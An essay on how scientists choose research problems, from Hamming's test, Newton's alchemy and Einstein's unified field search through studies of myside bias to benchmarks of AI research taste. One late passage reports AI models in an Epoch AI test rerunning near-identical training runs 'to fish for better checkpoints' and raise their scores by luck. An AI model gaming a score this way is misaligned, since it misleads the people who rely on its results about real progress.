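### Hamming's test

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs for 30 years and helped found the theory of error-correcting codes, blamed many disappointing careers on poor choices of problem. In *You and Your Research*, a talk to industrial scientists, Hamming (1986) said that several mathematicians at Bell Labs were far more able than he was but produced less. He thought some lacked commitment and others wasted their energy fighting the organisation. But he also believed that the average scientist spends almost all of his time on problems he doesn't expect to be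 important.

For a while Hamming ate lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, then which of those they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't going to lead to anything important. He had to eat elsewhere after that, but months later one of them, Dave McCall, told Hamming he had thought about the question all summer. McCall soon became head of his department, and Hamming never heard of the others again. The story is weaker evidence than Hamming suggests, because McCall also told him that he had not changed his research.

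Hamming considered a problem important if solving it would matter a great deal and somebody had a reasonable way to start. Solving time travel, teleportation or antigravity would bring a Nobel Prize and any amount of money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there. He said they were not important "because we do not have an attack".

A rough numerical version of the test is to multiply the value of a solution by the chance of finding it. A researcher who solves 90% of her problems, each worth 1 unit, averages 0.9 units per problem. A less able colleague who solves 20% of his, each worth 10 units, averages 2. If both worked on time travel, their chances of success would be so close to zero that her greater ability would make no difference.

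A way to solve an important problem may appear years after the problem does. Hamming said great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He spent Friday afternoons, about 10% of his working time, on large questions such as how computers would change science. He noticed that people who kept their office doors shut got more done day to day, but ten years later they tended to be working on slightly the wrong things. He admitted he couldn't prove the door was the cause.

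A researcher can also improve a problem after starting on it. Hamming once used a digital computer for a military calculation that the best analog computers of the time couldn't do. His method was crude, but it was giving the right answer. Then he realised that people who used analog machines would search his report for flaws, and that the important task was to prove that a digital machine could beat theirs. He worked out an elegant method that gave the same results, and other people used it for years under his name.

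### Newton's alchemy and Einstein's unified field theory

Isaac Newton worked on alchemy for about 30 years and left roughly a million words on it. He copied out other alchemists' coded recipes, tried to decipher them and tested them in a furnace. Among other things, he wanted to turn one metal into another. Success would have had enormous consequences, but his methods could never have worked. Knocking a proton out of a mercury nucleus, which leaves gold, takes millions of times more energy than an atom has in a furnace.

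Nobody in the seventeenth century could have known that heat and chemicals cannot turn lead into gold. Many natural philosophers thought that all matter consists of the same kind of particles in different arrangements, and if they were right, heat and the proper ingredients might rearrange lead into gold. Robert Boyle, a leading chemist of the time, also hoped to make gold, and in 1689 he helped to repeal an old English law against it. Newton's approach therefore looked reasonable. The historian William Newman argues in *Newton the Alchemist* (2018) that alchemy even helped Newton's optics, because alchemists were used to taking substances apart and putting them back together, as Newton did with white light.

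Newton's case shows that Hamming's test is hard to apply, because a researcher can judge only whether an attack looks reasonable. Secrecy made this judgment harder for alchemists. By hiding their recipes they also hid their failures, so each newcomer had to repeat those failures. Newton himself published almost nothing on alchemy.

Albert Einstein spent much of his last 30 years looking for a unified field theory, a single set of equations for gravity and electromagnetism. He hoped that the theory would also explain the behaviour of particles. In the mid-1920s this was a reasonable project, because physicists knew of no other fundamental forces. James Clerk Maxwell had already united electricity, magnetism and light, and Einstein had reached general relativity partly by insisting on simple and general equations. In 1921 Theodor Kaluza had shown that adding a fifth dimension to general relativity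 produces equations for both gravity and electromagnetism.

Einstein's chances of success got worse in the 1930s. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and physicists soon concluded that two more forces, both missing from Einstein's theories, act inside atomic nuclei. In the 1960s, physicists united electromagnetism with one of them, the weak force, but they used quantum theory, which Einstein had hoped to explain by a deeper theory.

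Einstein knew that he would probably fail. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Einstein* (2007), he told a colleague that the attempt was worthwhile even if the chance of success was small, and that he could take the risk because he had already made his name, while a younger physicist could not. This was a sensible argument. A bet with one chance in 20 can be worth making even though it will probably fail, so his failure alone doesn't show that he chose badly in 1925. It is harder to defend how little he changed his approach after physicists discovered the nuclear forces.

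Hamming thought that fame makes such errors more likely. He had watched Walter Brattain, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, become unable to work on small problems within weeks of the award, even though large results often grow out of small problems. He also claimed that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. Einstein's search began years before he moved there in 1933, so the Institute can't have caused it. Hamming's remedy was to change fields about every seven years. If Einstein had followed that rule from 1925, he would have changed fields in 1932, the year Chadwick discovered the neutron.

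### Intelligence and rationality

On an intelligence test, the examiner chooses the problems and makes sure that each one has an answer and that the answer counts. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that such tests therefore leave out much of rationality, by which he means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. Someone may be able to consider the case against a cherished project but never do so unless asked.

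Stanovich and his colleague Richard West tested this in *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007). Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. In two experiments, 1,484 university students rated factual claims that bore on their sex, smoking, drinking or religion. Smokers and non-smokers, for example, rated a claim about smoking. In eight comparisons, the researchers found very little sign that the gap between the two sides was smaller among students with higher cognitive ability.

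In another experiment, American students read about a car that was much more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles. When it was a German car on sale in the United States, 78% wanted to ban it. When it was an American car on sale in Germany, 51% thought Germany should ban it. Again, the students with high test scores were about as biased as the others. University students differ less in ability than the whole population does, but a strong link between ability and bias should still have shown up.

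Stanovich's distinction works less well for rationality in general. He and his colleagues later built a long test of rational thinking, including probability, scientific reasoning and overconfidence. Scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, so intelligent people avoid many errors more often than others. Myside bias is unusual in having so little to do with intelligence.

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that ability makes people more biased. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the largest number. People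 who were good with numbers noticed the difference in rates more often. When the same figures appeared as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, these people noticed it mostly when the correct answer suited their politics, so political division was greatest among the most numerate.

This result has not held up well. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) found that politics affected people's answers, but did not find that it affected numerate people more. *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) also found no link between the two. On present evidence, intelligence neither cures myside bias nor makes it worse. None of the participants in these experiments had to choose a research problem, but a scientist deciding whether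 to abandon one is judging evidence about his own side.

### How artists and scientists choose

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied how 31 art students in Chicago chose a problem to work on. They put 27 objects on a table and asked each student to arrange some of them and draw the result. Some students quickly picked a few objects and began to draw. Others handled many objects, examined them closely and kept changing the arrangement after they had started drawing. Judges rated the second group's drawings as more original. *The Creative Vision* (1976), the book about the study, reports that these students also tended to be more successful as artists about seven years later.

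The study suggests that finding a problem is partly a separate skill from solving it. But with 31 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Students who took more trouble over the objects may also have cared more about art, which could explain their later success.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), by Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans, analysed millions of abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry to see how scientists choose what to study. It treated each paper as a set of links between chemicals and checked whether earlier papers had already made those links. Most papers kept to known links, and the share of riskier papers did not grow as knowledge did. Papers that introduced a new chemical or a new link tended to attract more citations, but not enough to make up for the greater risk that such work would produce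 nothing to publish.

Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a paper with 10 citations, while a risky one has a 40% chance of producing a paper with 15. On average the safe project earns nine citations and the risky one six. A clever scientist who wants a career will choose the safe project, even if science would gain more from the risky one. The scientist has solved the problem of getting ahead, and the fault lies in the rewards. Foster and his colleagues also found that winners of major prizes had taken more risks, although a study of winners leaves out everyone who took the same risks and failed.

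In *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon plots possible projects by feasibility and interest, meaning how much each would add to knowledge. He advises against choosing a project if another is both easier and more interesting. Of the rest, he suggests easier problems for new students, who need early success, and harder ones for experienced researchers. He also advises people to take about three months to choose, because saving a few weeks at the start can lose them years. Interest and feasibility are close to Hamming's consequences and attack. Alon's essay draws on his experience of running a laboratory, and he did not test whether students who follow the advice do better.

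### Testing research taste in machines

AI systems allow more controlled tests, because a researcher can give many models the same choices and budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests the last two with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model, each with a fixed goal and a score. The model being tested only proposes experiments, and a separate AI system writes the code and runs them, so the result depends much less on programming skill.

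Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful computer chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reaches an expert's final score after 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, released in 2023, had 0.03. So this part of research taste can be measured, and machines have acquired it quickly, perhaps without being trained for it directly.

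Extra thought seems to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often predicted the results and listed reasons to stop an experiment early. It was about 1.4 times as efficient, although the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no improvement.

The models did worse when the goal was less clear. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing new either, so the tasks may not have required novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure the ability to pick problems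 worth solving.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave models more freedom. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

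*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a training method that resembles how people learn. A model tries a task, such as writing a program, then reviews its attempt alongside feedback, such as an error message. With this feedback, it can often identify which parts it should have written differently. Training then moves the model towards the choices it would have made if it had started with the feedback. Ordinary training of this kind uses much less information, often only whether the attempt succeeded.

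Neither AI model found anything comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The reruns solved the wrong problem, because they could raise the score without improving the method.

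Models also failed because they couldn't carry out a good idea or abandoned it too soon. Owen and Bye report that newer models did not match the results of the human method, even though they had probably read about it during training. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build it but gave up after several discouraging experiments.

In both tests, people still decided what needed improving. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI researchers use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, and it reports two case studies of more open-ended work. In each, AI agents had several days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results.

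Anthropic has come closer to testing the choice of problem. Its TASTE benchmark, a separate project from TasteVal, contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Because the benchmark is so small, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than chance.

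The researchers' preferences are an uncertain standard. Before they discussed their ratings and set aside the ones they were unsure of, other researchers agreed with them only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that the benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than how the research turned out, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them.
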